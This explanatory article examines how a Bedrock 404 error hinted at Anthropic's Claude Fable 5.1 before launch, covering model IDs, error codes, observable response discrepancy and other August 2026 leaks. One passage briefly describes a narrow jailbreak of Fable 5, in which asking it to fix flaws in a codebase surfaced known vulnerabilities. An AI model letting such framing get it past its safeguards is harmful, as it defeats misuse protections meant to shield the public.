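# The Amazon Bedrock error that pointed to Claude Fable 5.1

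## What was reported on 31 August 2026

On 31 August 2026 the online outlet RuntimeWire reported an error from Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud customers use AI models. Someone had requested "Claude Fable 5.1", a model that Bedrock did not list and that Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, had not announced. Bedrock returned a 404 ("not found") error, but it returned a different error for invalid model names. RuntimeWire took this difference as a sign that Anthropic might be preparing a point release, a numbered update within a model generation, to follow Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched in June.

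RuntimeWire published its report at 16:41 UTC on 31 August, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. The Apple news site 9to5Mac had published a story on the launch, Hall (2026), *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, by 18:10 UTC on 1 September, so the release came at most about twenty-five and a half hours after the report. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), announced the same day that customers could use Fable 5.1 on Bedrock. Axios also covered the launch in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

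The guess was right about the model's existence, its name and one of the places where it would appear. Whether the error was a good reason for the guess is harder to judge, and depends largely on how companies rent AI models from cloud providers.

### Bedrock and model IDs

Bedrock belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power on Amazon's servers. A company that wants a language model inside its own software, say to sort insurance claims, writes a program that sends text to Bedrock over the internet. Bedrock runs the text through the model the company has picked and returns the answer. Bedrock carries models from Anthropic and other developers, so every request has to include a model ID, an exact string of characters that identifies the model. The ID for Fable 5 is `anthropic.claude-fable-5` on Bedrock and `claude-fable-5` on the Claude API, Anthropic's own service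 for programmers. RuntimeWire called such a string a "slug", a web developers' term for the readable part of a web address.

The IDs follow a pattern, so outsiders can guess them. *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post from launch day, gives the new model's ID as `claude-fable-5-1`, which is close to what anyone would have guessed from the old model's ID. Anyone with an AWS account could therefore have asked Bedrock for Fable 5.1 before it was listed, without a leaked document or a contact at Amazon. The request itself is not evidence of Anthropic's plans, so any information about them had to come from Bedrock's reply.

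A request also has to go to an endpoint, the web address that receives it. Bedrock has two endpoints for Claude models, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's reference card for developers, lists both. Anyone repeating a test has to know which endpoint the tester used, because the two may word their errors differently.

Anthropic sells its models through its own apps and the Claude API, and also through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Fable 5 came out in June, AWS (2026) told customers that Bedrock would keep their data within Amazon's infrastructure and let them choose the region where it stays. They could also combine the model with AWS-managed tools, including Guardrails, which filters a model's inputs and outputs, and Knowledge Bases, which connects a model to a company's own documents. For a bank that already keeps its records on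 AWS and whose lawyers have approved Amazon as a supplier, using Bedrock is much simpler than starting afresh with an AI company. Anthropic's motives are less well documented, but it presumably gains customers it would otherwise have to win one at a time.

Amazon's cloud offers Claude through two services. Amazon runs Bedrock, while Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS, its own platform, which customers log in to and pay for through Amazon. RuntimeWire's report concerned Bedrock, so the error came from Amazon's software. Anthropic's engineers may have had no role in how the error was worded or whether it could reveal an unreleased model.

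The release dates help explain why people would look for signs of a new Claude model on Bedrock. AWS announced Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, in both cases on the day Anthropic launched the model. Somebody has to register the model ID and configure the model before the first customer can call it, a step called staging. Models of Fable's class need extra work because Anthropic decided in June to keep all traffic on them for 30 days, so that it could investigate misuse, and applied the rule to other companies' platforms as well as its own. A cloud platform is therefore likely to hold traces of an unannounced model for some time before launch, and a careless error message can reveal them.

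### One model under two names

Anthropic releases its most capable model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company's description of the September pair as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical and safety document released with them, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of a single large language model. The names are also near-synonyms, and Vonk points to a footnote in the Fable 5 announcement which explains that the Latin *fabula* and the Greek *mythos* both mean "that which is told".

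The safeguards are mostly classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests in risky areas. For Fable 5, Anthropic set them to cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice of the switch. Anthropic wrote that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5.

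Mythos 5 was the version with some of those safeguards lifted, and it was available only to vetted organisations. The Mythos name is older than Fable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic did not release the model more widely because it did not yet have safeguards it trusted. Its solution was Fable, which offered the same capabilities for ordinary work but restricted their use in dangerous areas.

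This makes the word "fable" in the tested name somewhat significant. A Fable ID, if Amazon really had registered one, would point to a model meant for general sale, whereas a Mythos ID could stay on a cloud for months for a few approved customers and never lead to a public launch.

### Fable 5 from June to August

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June as the first Mythos-class model for general use. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was deliberately conservative with the safeguards and that they would sometimes catch legitimate scientific or security work.

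Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The directive did not bar American customers, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available.

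Most of the available information about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which received the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no specifics. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. From what Anthropic had seen, the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. Anthropic said that other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

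Anthropic based its argument on the difference between a narrow jailbreak, which works in particular circumstances, and a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Nobody testing Fable 5 had yet found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic conceded that somebody probably would one day. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. That may well be right, but it is Anthropic's account of the dispute, and the other party's evidence was not public.

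The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform and apps the next day. Bove (2026) reported the return for Fortune in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The "two-week" in the headline is a little short, since 1 July was the nineteenth day after the order.

Customers already had reason to want a new version before the August error. Many had found the safeguards too strict. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios around the September launch that his users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly for that reason. Anthropic had promised to narrow the safeguards as quickly as it could, and had written in its June launch post of more capable models "arriving in the coming months". It was therefore reasonable to expect a successor at the end of the summer, even without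 the Bedrock error.

For most of June, no customer could use Fable 5, even though it had launched with a price and a published ID. A model can be unavailable because it does not exist, because its maker has yet to release it, or because a government has ordered it off the market, and a bare "not found" error would not show which.

### The claim and its source

RuntimeWire reported that a request for Fable 5.1 returned a 404 error, while requests for invalid model names returned a different error. The 404 alone would have meant very little, since "not found" is also a reasonable reply to a request for a model that does not exist. But if Bedrock's software had handled Fable 5.1 like any other invalid name, the two errors should have matched. One explanation for the difference is that Amazon had already added the model to its systems and blocked customers from using it.

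RuntimeWire called the response a "narrow clue" and wrote only that preparations for a release "may be underway". That caution was about right for the evidence, which concerned one name on one cloud service and could still have had an explanation unrelated to a coming launch.

RuntimeWire cited only one source, a post on X by @synthwavedd, an account that shares leaks about unreleased AI models. RuntimeWire was relaying someone else's test, so its article would have repeated any mistake in that test, such as a mistyped name or a comparison made under different conditions.

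An outsider can't check for such a slip because the exact ID in the request, the endpoint that received it, the text of the two errors and the invalid names used for comparison have not been traced. The choice of invalid names matters because a service might reject a jumble of letters for its shape, but reject a well-formed name for a model that Anthropic has never made, such as `anthropic.claude-fable-7`, only after looking for it and finding nothing. If the tester compared Fable 5.1 only with jumbles, the different error might mean only that "Claude Fable 5.1" looks like a proper model name. The case for a real, hidden model would be much stronger if the tester also tried well-formed invented names and got the same error as for the jumbles.

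On 31 August, anyone with a Bedrock account could have settled the question in a few minutes by trying both kinds of name. This was possible for about a day. Once Fable 5.1 went on sale, its ID led to a working model, and nobody could reproduce the reply the tester got.

RuntimeWire also rewrote the article after the launch, at the same web address and under a new headline that presented the release as confirmation of the earlier report. News sites often update stories in place, but a reader who follows an old link to this forecast now finds a version written after the outcome was known. News search results still show the opening of the first version.

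"Confirmation" is also somewhat too strong a word. The launch confirmed that Anthropic had a Fable 5.1 and had been about to release it, but not that this was the reason for the 404. Even with the model a day from release, the error could have had an ordinary cause in the way Bedrock checks names.

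## How Bedrock answers a request for a model it will not serve

RuntimeWire based its inference on a mismatch between two error messages. How much such a mismatch can reveal depends on where in Bedrock each request failed. AWS documents most of the checks a request must pass but not the order in which it runs them, which matters because the sender normally sees only the first failure.

### The path of a request

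A program that uses Fable 5 through Bedrock sends its request to an address that contains the name of an endpoint and a Region, Amazon's term for a group of data centres in one part of the world (`us-east-1` is Northern Virginia). The request must also prove which AWS account it comes from. AWS's *Inference using Anthropic Messages API* says it can do this with an API key or a signature computed from the account's credentials. AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes* lists separate errors for an unknown key, a badly formed signature and an expired timestamp, none of which depends on the model. So nobody can query Bedrock anonymously, and Amazon can presumably see which account asked for Fable 5.1, even if outsiders can't.

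Bedrock then has to read the model ID. For InvokeModel, the basic command for running a model on bedrock-runtime, the ID is part of the request URL. AWS's *InvokeModel* limits the ID to between 1 and 2,048 characters, and one of the permitted patterns accepts any combination of letters, digits, hyphens, colons and full stops. `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1`, `anthropic.claude-fable-7` and `banana` all match it. A format check would reject an ID containing an exclamation mark, but most invented names would pass and have to fail later.

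AWS does not describe how Bedrock finds the model. A lookup is a fairly safe inference, because something has to connect the text of an ID with the computers that run the model. AWS's reference page for *get_foundation_model_availability*, a command that reports a model's status, gives some idea of what Amazon's records contain. The command's reply has separate fields for the sales agreement, the account's authorisation, its entitlement to the model and the model's availability in the Region. So a model could presumably have a record and still be closed to every customer.

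The permission checks are much better documented. AWS's *Request access to models* explains that customers can use all Bedrock models by default if they have the right permissions for AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for other companies' software. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InvokeModel API errors in Amazon Bedrock?* adds other conditions, including the user's own permission to run models, a valid payment method and, for Anthropic's models on bedrock-runtime, a one-time form about the intended use. AWS also restricts some accounts in ways that the Bedrock console does not show.

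Some of these checks could come before the lookup. Amazon's permission rules identify a model by a text string, so software can compare the string with the rules without checking whether the model exists.

AWS's documentation says that for models of Fable's class, Bedrock also checks the account's data-retention setting. The model then runs unless one of Fable 5.1's classifiers blocks the request. AWS warns developers that in this case Bedrock returns status code 200, which indicates success, with a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A block by the safeguards therefore produces a different kind of reply from the errors discussed here.

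### Three IDs and two endpoints

Fable 5.1 has three IDs on bedrock-runtime: the base ID, `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1`, and the same ID with a `us.` or `global.` prefix. With `us.`, Bedrock may send the request to any of several Regions in North America, and with `global.`, it may send it anywhere in the world that offers the model. AWS calls these routing rules inference profiles. A `us.` request from Northern Virginia can end up there, in Ohio or in Oregon, while one from central Canada can also stay in Canada.

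The choice of prefix can change the error. In AWS's current table for Fable 5.1, no Region offers the model on bedrock-runtime without one of these routing rules. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*, a request with the base ID of an older model sold in the same way fails with a 400 error. The error message contains the ID and advice to use an inference profile that includes the model. This indicates that Bedrock has a record of the model, because it would otherwise have no reason to recommend a profile.

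The prefixes do not work on bedrock-mantle. LiteLLM is a tool that connects programs to many companies' models, and *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, part of its manual, warns that an ID with `us.` in front returns a 404 there. AWS recommends the other endpoint, bedrock-runtime, for new applications, partly because it works with Amazon's own developer kits and logging. Requests and errors on bedrock-mantle follow the format of Anthropic's Claude API, so its errors have names such as `not_found_error` where bedrock-runtime has `ResourceNotFoundException`.

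A model can also be available on one endpoint but not the other. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* notes that Fable 5.2, which followed Fable 5.1 in November, is available only on bedrock-runtime.

Fable 5 itself went through this in July. On the day the model came back from its suspension, a tester at Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, tried it on Bedrock in several ways. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records the results:

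- The `us.` ID on bedrock-runtime worked.
- The `global.` ID on bedrock-runtime produced an internal server error from Northern Virginia and a data-retention error from Tokyo.
- bedrock-mantle returned a 404 in all five Regions the tester tried, with the message "The model 'anthropic.claude-fable-5' does not exist".

On the same day and with the same account, Bedrock returned one working response and three different errors for a model that was on sale. Anyone who had tried only bedrock-mantle could easily have concluded that Amazon did not have Fable 5.

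### What the error codes mean

Of the ten errors listed in AWS's reference for InvokeModel, the three below are the most useful for working out whether a model exists. The last column draws on AWS's troubleshooting pages and the cases in this section.

| Error | Status code | AWS's definition, in brief | Some documented causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValidationException | 400, bad request | The input breaks one of Bedrock's rules | Incorrect ID; model missing from the Region; base ID where Bedrock needs an inference profile; wrong data-retention mode |
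| AccessDeniedException | 403, forbidden | The sender lacks permission | No permission to run models; missing Marketplace permissions; restriction on the account |
| ResourceNotFoundException | 404, not found | Bedrock did not find the resource | Incorrect ID; model missing from the Region |

Bedrock's errors for badly written requests, forbidden models and missing models overlap in practice, although their names suggest separate categories. AWS's *How do I resolve validation exceptions in Amazon Bedrock?* lists a 400 error for an incorrect ID, with the message "The provided model identifier is invalid" (the invalid-ID error). AWS's guide to InvokeModel errors lists the same message alongside a 404, "Could not resolve the foundation model from the provided model identifier". AWS attributes both to configuration problems and advises checking the Region and the ID in either case.

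AWS therefore documents two different replies to what looks like the same mistake, and doesn't explain what decides between them. That is the detail an outsider would most need to interpret a test like the one RuntimeWire reported. One guess that fits the wording is that one part of the software produces the 400 when it can't interpret an ID, and another produces the 404 when it can't find the model.

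AWS's list of common errors includes FTUFormNotFilled, which also has status code 404 and means that the customer has not submitted the form about the intended use. In that case the model is on sale, and the customer can fix the problem by submitting the form. InvokeModel also has a ModelNotReadyException, with status code 429, for a model that is "not ready to serve inference requests". This error seems intended for a short wait rather than for an unreleased model whose launch might be weeks away, because Amazon's developer kits automatically retry the request up to five times when they receive it.

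### Three requests compared

A tester can find a hidden model without access to Amazon's records. As a hypothetical example, suppose it is late August and Amazon has registered Fable 5.1 but kept it closed to customers. The tester sends three requests from one account to one endpoint in one Region, changing only the model ID.

| ID | State of the model | Reply if Bedrock conceals the model | Reply if Bedrock reveals it |
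|---|---|---|---|
| `anthropic.banana` | No record | 400, invalid ID | 400, invalid ID |
| `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1` | Record exists, closed | 400, invalid ID | 404, not found |
| `anthropic.claude-fable-5` | Open | 200, with an answer | 200, with an answer |

The successful request for Fable 5 is a control. It shows that the account, address and request format are correct, so any failure must be related to the ID. The request for `anthropic.banana` is a baseline that shows how Bedrock replies to a name that certainly doesn't belong to a model.

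If Bedrock conceals the model, Fable 5.1 and the banana get the same error. The tester therefore can't determine from matching errors whether Bedrock has the model, since a well-designed service would return them either way.

If Bedrock reveals the model, the software has looked up both names and found a record only for Fable 5.1. The request for `anthropic.banana` then fails with a 400, while the request for Fable 5.1 reaches a later check, which finds that the model is closed and returns a 404. Neither message mentions an unreleased model, but the tester can compare them and see that the software treats the two names differently. A record for Fable 5.1 would explain the difference.

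The example assumes that only a record can distinguish the two names. The later discussion of the evidence covers whether that was true on 31 August.

### A 404 that hides nothing

This is a well-known type of security flaw, listed as CWE-204 (observable response discrepancy) in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws maintained by the non-profit MITRE. A program has the flaw if its responses differ in a way that lets an outsider work out something that should be private.

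Login pages are the usual example. A careless site shows "incorrect password" for a wrong password and "no such user" for an unknown email address. An attacker with a list of addresses from another leak can try them all and learn which ones have accounts from the "incorrect password" replies. On a shopping site, this mostly helps the attacker choose whose password to guess, but on a dating site or a clinic's patient portal, the existence of the account may itself be secret. Sites usually prevent this by showing the same message in both cases, such as "incorrect email or password".

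Identical error messages don't always hide whether an account exists. If a site runs its slow password check only when the account exists, an attacker can tell the cases apart by timing the responses. Bedrock could in principle have the same problem if its identical errors arrived after different delays, though nothing in RuntimeWire's report concerned timing.

A 404 is an odd error to reveal a secret, because web standards let servers use it to hide things. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard most engineers call RFC 9110, says the code means that the server either did not find what the sender asked for or "is not willing to disclose that one exists". The standard also lets a server conceal a forbidden resource by sending a 404 instead of a 403 ("forbidden"), which would suggest that the resource exists. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, does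 this with private projects. A stranger who guesses the address of one gets the same "not found" error as for a project that never existed.

A 404 can conceal a resource only if requests for absent resources also get a 404 with the same text. If Bedrock answers an invented ID with a 400, then a 404 for an unreleased model reveals about as much as a 403. Whoever wrote the check for closed models may well have followed the standard correctly, while a colleague chose a different, equally sensible code for invalid IDs. Each check would look fine on its own, but the difference between their responses would reveal that the unreleased model exists.

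### Errors that depended on the model

Customers had already seen Bedrock return an error that occurs only for a real model. In June, people who switched to Fable 5 got a 400 error with the message "data retention mode 'default' is not available for this model". Fuentes explains the cause in *How to Fix Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Error on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide written for AWS. Fable 5 is a Covered Model, Anthropic's label for Claude models with extra data-retention, safety-review and access rules, and Bedrock would not run it until the customer agreed to the data retention.

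To decide whether a customer has agreed, Bedrock determines a retention mode for each request. It checks the project's setting, then the account's, then the model's default, and uses the first that isn't `inherit`. New accounts start at `inherit`, so their requests for Fable 5 used the model's default, a mode called `default`. Fable 5 accepted only `provider_data_share`, so Bedrock rejected these requests before the model processed any text.

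Bedrock can't run that comparison for `anthropic.banana`, because a made-up model has no list of accepted modes. The error is therefore good evidence that Bedrock has a configured record for the requested model. If a tester had got this error for Fable 5.1 on 31 August, it would have left very little doubt that Bedrock had a record for that model.

Fable 5.1 requires a mode called `aws_review`, under which Amazon keeps the data and may review it. According to AWS, if a customer hasn't chosen that mode, the bedrock-mantle endpoint lists the model as unavailable, while the bedrock-runtime endpoint returns a ValidationException to requests. Fuentes shows a status report of the first kind for Fable 5. It repeated the model's ID, gave the status as "unavailable" and stated the reason, details that would be as helpful to a leaker as they are to a customer.

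While Fable 5 was off the market in June, Anthropic's own service answered requests for it with a 404 `not_found_error`, even though the model existed. In *Error*, the blogger claudehowto (2026) quotes the message from two bug reports by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool: "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." A link to Anthropic's page about the suspension followed. The message was meant to send people to another model, not to hide the withdrawal, which Anthropic had announced itself.

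The wording of the error, unlike the status code alone, made clear that the model existed. But Classmethod's July test of bedrock-mantle showed that the wording isn't always reliable. Within a single summer, a 404 for a Claude model has meant either that Anthropic had withdrawn the model or that one of Amazon's two endpoints did not yet have it.

### What Amazon sets up before a launch

AWS does not publish its procedure for staging a model, but the finished product shows most of what the work must include.

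The model needs IDs that Bedrock recognises at each endpoint that will serve it. It also needs inference profiles, with a list of destination Regions for every Region where a request can start. For Fable 5.1, AWS's table lists 33 Regions from which customers can use the `global.` ID. The model also needs an entry in AWS Marketplace. Fable 5.1's product ID there differs from the one in AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, so Amazon listed the new version separately.

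The Marketplace entry needs an agreement that customers can accept. Classmethod's *I tried out Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes how, the day after the model came out, an employee had to request the available offers and accept one before sending a first prompt. The employee then set the retention mode through a direct call to Amazon's servers, because the Bedrock console had no button for it. Amazon must also have prepared the retention rule, the limits on how much each account can use the model, and a documentation page with all the IDs.

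Amazon doesn't finish all of this at once. Channy (2026), announcing Fable 5 on the AWS News Blog, listed two launch Regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and promised console support for bedrock-mantle later. By 1 July, Classmethod's tester found the model active in five Regions, which no longer included Stockholm. The model was missing from bedrock-mantle on 1 July but was present four days later.

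Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) prints the record that had appeared on bedrock-mantle. At first the record had the status "unavailable", because the account's retention setting on that endpoint was still `inherit`. Bedrock had therefore registered a model that this particular customer could not use. The record also contains a creation time, which converts to midnight UTC on 1 June, eight days before Anthropic announced Fable 5. This is weak evidence of when Amazon began staging the model, because such a round time looks more like something a person typed in than an automatic log entry.

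These dates all come from after a launch, but there is no obvious reason the work before a launch would be tidier. If Amazon adds a model's parts one by one, only some of Bedrock's software will recognise the ID for a time, and odd errors are most likely then.

### Why Amazon might keep the errors different

Developers would be frustrated if Bedrock fixed this by returning one error for every model that a customer can't use. A developer who has mistyped an ID needs to correct the spelling, one without Marketplace permissions needs to find an administrator, and one with the wrong retention mode has to make a decision about privacy. If all of them received "not found", they would have to try each remedy in turn, and many would write to AWS Support.

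Bedrock's existing errors are already vague enough to waste people's time. In December 2025, a Japanese developer got the invalid-ID error for a correct ID after sending the request to the wrong Region. The developer couldn't find an explanation online and so wrote one, *BedrockでモデルIDが合っているのに「The provided model identifier is invalid」と出てしまう* (roughly, "'The provided model identifier is invalid' appears in Bedrock even though the model ID is correct"; amixedcolor, 2025). If Bedrock returned the same error for every problem, there would be many more posts like it.

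The conflict is smaller for unannounced models, though, because no ordinary customer needs help requesting a model that Anthropic hasn't announced. Amazon could keep its detailed errors for public models and return the same error for every unannounced model as for `anthropic.banana`, without hurting honest developers. The few accounts that test a model before launch could still get the detailed errors. Amazon would not need to hide models that are public but restricted, such as Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic lists them openly.

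Hiding a secret model this way would be hard to engineer. Every check that can stop a request would have to return exactly the invalid-ID error for that model, with the same code and wording, on both endpoints and in every Region. One missed check would be enough to reveal that the model exists. It is unclear whether Amazon would think this worth the effort. A leaky model ID mostly gives away a product name, in this case about a day early, which is less harmful than a leaky login page that can expose customers to theft or blackmail.

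## Other signs of Fable 5.1 in August 2026

By the time @synthwavedd posted the Bedrock test, people who follow AI leaks had been talking about a new Anthropic model for most of the month. Anyone could check some of the evidence, such as a model ID in a program's files. The rest consisted of people's claims about Anthropic's plans, and the most specific of these also came from @synthwavedd.

### An unnamed model

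In early August, people talked about an unnamed model that Anthropic was supposedly using internally. This was a safe guess, because a company like Anthropic nearly always has a model in development. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest retirement date for each active model, which is a year after its launch (9 June 2027 for Fable 5, for example). Counting back from these dates, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. It was presumably working on all three in August as well as on Fable 5.1, so the unnamed model could have been any of the four.

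A more specific guess, from 10 August, was that the next model would have looser classifiers. This was mostly right. Anthropic wrote in the September system card that Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. They are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because Fable 5.1 is more capable in cybersecurity and Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin. The guess didn't require inside information, since Anthropic had already promised the change in June.

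### The claims of 19 and 20 August

On 19 August, a more concrete claim was circulating, from @synthwavedd, that Anthropic was running a limited test of the new model among Fable 5 users.

A company can run such a test without telling anyone. It sends a small share of the old model's requests to the new model and compares the results, while users still see the old model's name. Some users may feel that the answers have improved, but that is poor evidence, because the quality of a language model's answers to the same question can vary from day to day.

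A question about recent events would have been a better check. AWS lists June 2026 as Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so its training data can't have covered anything later, including its own suspension on 12 June. A user could have turned off web search and asked about the suspension. A correct, detailed answer would have been strong evidence of a newer model, unless Anthropic's standing instructions to the model mentioned it. A wrong answer would have shown very little, since most users would still have been talking to Fable 5, and even Fable 5.1's training data might have included only the first few days of June.

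The launch doesn't settle whether the test took place. A limited test in mid-August fits a release on 1 September quite well, but it would also have fitted one in October, and Anthropic could have released the model without such a test.

On 20 August @synthwavedd added that Anthropic would wait for OpenAI's Astra model before launching. Anthropic would have some reason to wait, since the company that launches second can compare its scores with its rival's and adjust its price. But the claim is about Anthropic's motive, and launch dates are weak evidence of motive because a company may launch second by choice or because its model wasn't ready sooner. Outsiders could not check the claim in August, and the release of Fable 5.1 did not confirm it.

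### Melon and marshmallow

Developers also saw two unfamiliar model IDs, `claude-melon-eap` and `claude-marshmallow-eap`, just before the week of 24 August. The earlier of two Chinese reports, 机器之心's *刚刚，Claude两个新模型曝光* (2026; roughly, "Two new Claude models just leaked"), appeared at 06:01 Beijing time on 24 August (22:01 UTC on 23 August).

机器之心, a Chinese outlet that covers AI, reported that a developer had found the names in Anthropic's API and that several others had confirmed them there and on the chat service Discord. The outlet took "eap" to stand for "early access program", which would mean that Anthropic had opened the models to a small number of outside developers. Early testers preferred Marshmallow to Melon, and some thought Marshmallow was better to talk to than Opus 5, which Anthropic had released a month before.

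The second report, 新智元's *Anthropic新模型偷吃瓜！最强Fable 5爆冷* (2026), appeared less than an hour and a half later and gives third-party apps and Discord as the sources of the names. It spells one of them `claude-mashmallow-eap`, without the "r" in "marshmallow". That may be only a typing error, but a request with one wrong letter in the model ID fails, so anyone trying to repeat the discovery would first have had to work out which spelling was right.

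Both outlets reported that neither model was at Fable's level. If that was correct, the names were evidence that Anthropic had other models close to release, but not evidence for Fable 5.1. People who expected an announcement soon therefore had a reason to expect one about a different model.

Guesses about the names were mixed. 新智元 relayed the view that Marshmallow was probably an Opus model, perhaps Opus 5.1, and that Melon was closer to Sonnet, with a launch the following week at the earliest. Anthropic never released an Opus 5.1. The next Opus was 5.5, four weeks after the report, and Sonnet 5.5 followed six days later. These may well be Marshmallow and Melon, since they belong to the product lines 新智元 mentioned and came out within a week of each other. But this is still a guess, because Anthropic's model list contains only the public names.

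Fable 5.1 launched the following week, but counting the names as an early sighting of it would mean accepting the outlets' timing while rejecting what their sources said about the models' abilities. 机器之心 was more cautious about timing, suggesting a release in the next month and warning that Anthropic might rename, merge or cancel models with such code names. It also cited an analysis that put Anthropic's pace in 2026 at about one important update every two weeks. New models alone came less often, with launches about three and a half weeks apart on average from Opus 4.6 on 5 February to Opus 5 on 24 July.

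新智元 suggested that Anthropic might be in a hurry because American businesses were making little use of Fable 5, citing figures from the payments company Ramp. A month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of what they spent. But Fable 5 had been off the market for more than half of that month, and many companies would have moved their work to another model during that time. The figures are therefore weak evidence that customers had tried Fable 5 and rejected it.

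### A date, and a Sonnet 5.1

By 27 August, @synthwavedd was claiming that Fable 5.1 could be released the next day, perhaps with a Sonnet 5.1. Either the account still held to its claim about Astra and expected OpenAI to launch almost immediately, or it had changed its mind within a week.

Nothing came out on the Friday @synthwavedd had suggested, and Fable 5.1 arrived four days later, on Tuesday. That is a fairly good forecast for anyone planning a week's work, but its accuracy is hard to judge because the account said only that a launch "could" happen. The miss is unsurprising if that meant a one-in-five chance, but the forecast was wrong if it meant a Friday launch was likely.

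Anthropic never released a Sonnet 5.1. Its model list goes from `claude-sonnet-5` to `claude-sonnet-5-5`. A short-lived model in between would still be on the list, because Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and the list, which covers changes up to late November, still includes models retired in February. The model that accompanied Fable 5.1 was Mythos 5.1.

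There was already reason to doubt the name Sonnet 5.1 on 27 August. 机器之心 had mentioned a leak of a Sonnet 5.5 from less than three weeks before, and that name turned out to be correct. A Sonnet 5.1 would have had to come out between Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, and a 5.5 that was apparently already in preparation. Perhaps @synthwavedd assumed that Sonnet would follow the same numbering as Fable.

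### The morning of the launch

The most direct evidence of the name came on 1 September in version 2.1.257 of Anthropic's Claude Code, which contained the names `claude-fable-5-1` and `claude-mythos-5-1`. Claude Code runs on users' own computers, so people can search its files for model IDs without sending a request to Anthropic or interpreting an error message.

*Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026), written for Classmethod, summarises the tool's change log. The entry for version 2.1.257 adds Fable 5.1 as the default Fable model and lists its price and its million-token context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). A company writes such an entry for customers who are about to use the model, so the doubts about the Bedrock error don't apply to it.

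The version also appeared very late. Ishikawa dates it to 1 September without giving an hour, and links to Anthropic's X post announcing the models. The post's ID number encodes the time it was posted, which was 18:03 UTC. Counting from midnight UTC, the version appeared at most about eighteen hours before the announcement, and possibly much closer to it.

The previous public version, 2.1.252, came out on 31 August, the day of RuntimeWire's report. Ishikawa's summary lists only repairs for it and no new model. Versions 2.1.253 to 2.1.256 are missing from both the change log and npm, the public registry that distributes the program. But version 2.1.258 repairs a fault that, according to the same summary, began in version 2.1.255, so Anthropic had evidently made at least one of the missing versions without publishing it. Its engineers may have added support for Fable 5.1 in those versions,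 although a gap in version numbers would have been very weak evidence that a launch was coming.

The change log also describes a situation similar to the one on Bedrock. Some companies route Claude Code requests through a gateway, a server between the program and the model. A gateway that does not yet support Fable 5.1 rejects the name, so the shortcut `fable` continued to select Fable 5 for these users. Even after the launch, a request for Fable 5.1 could therefore work on one system and fail on another.

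Support documents also mentioned Fable 5.1 some hours before the launch. A help page is less exact than a model ID, but a company has little reason to write one for a model it doesn't intend to release soon. Help pages have to be ready at launch, so someone probably published this one a little early.

### How the signs turned out

When claims made together had different outcomes, the table lists them separately. A claim is scored "right" if it came true, regardless of how hard it was to guess.

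| Date | Sign or claim | Origin | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Anthropic has an unnamed new model | Speculation | Four new models followed by 7 October | Never settled which one |
| 10 August | The next model will have looser classifiers | Guess | Fewer wrongly blocked requests than Fable 5 at launch | Right |
| 19 August | Limited test among Fable 5 users | @synthwavedd | The launch fits a test but does not show there was one | Never settled |
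| 20 August | Anthropic will wait for Astra | @synthwavedd | The launch did not reveal Anthropic's motive | Never settled |
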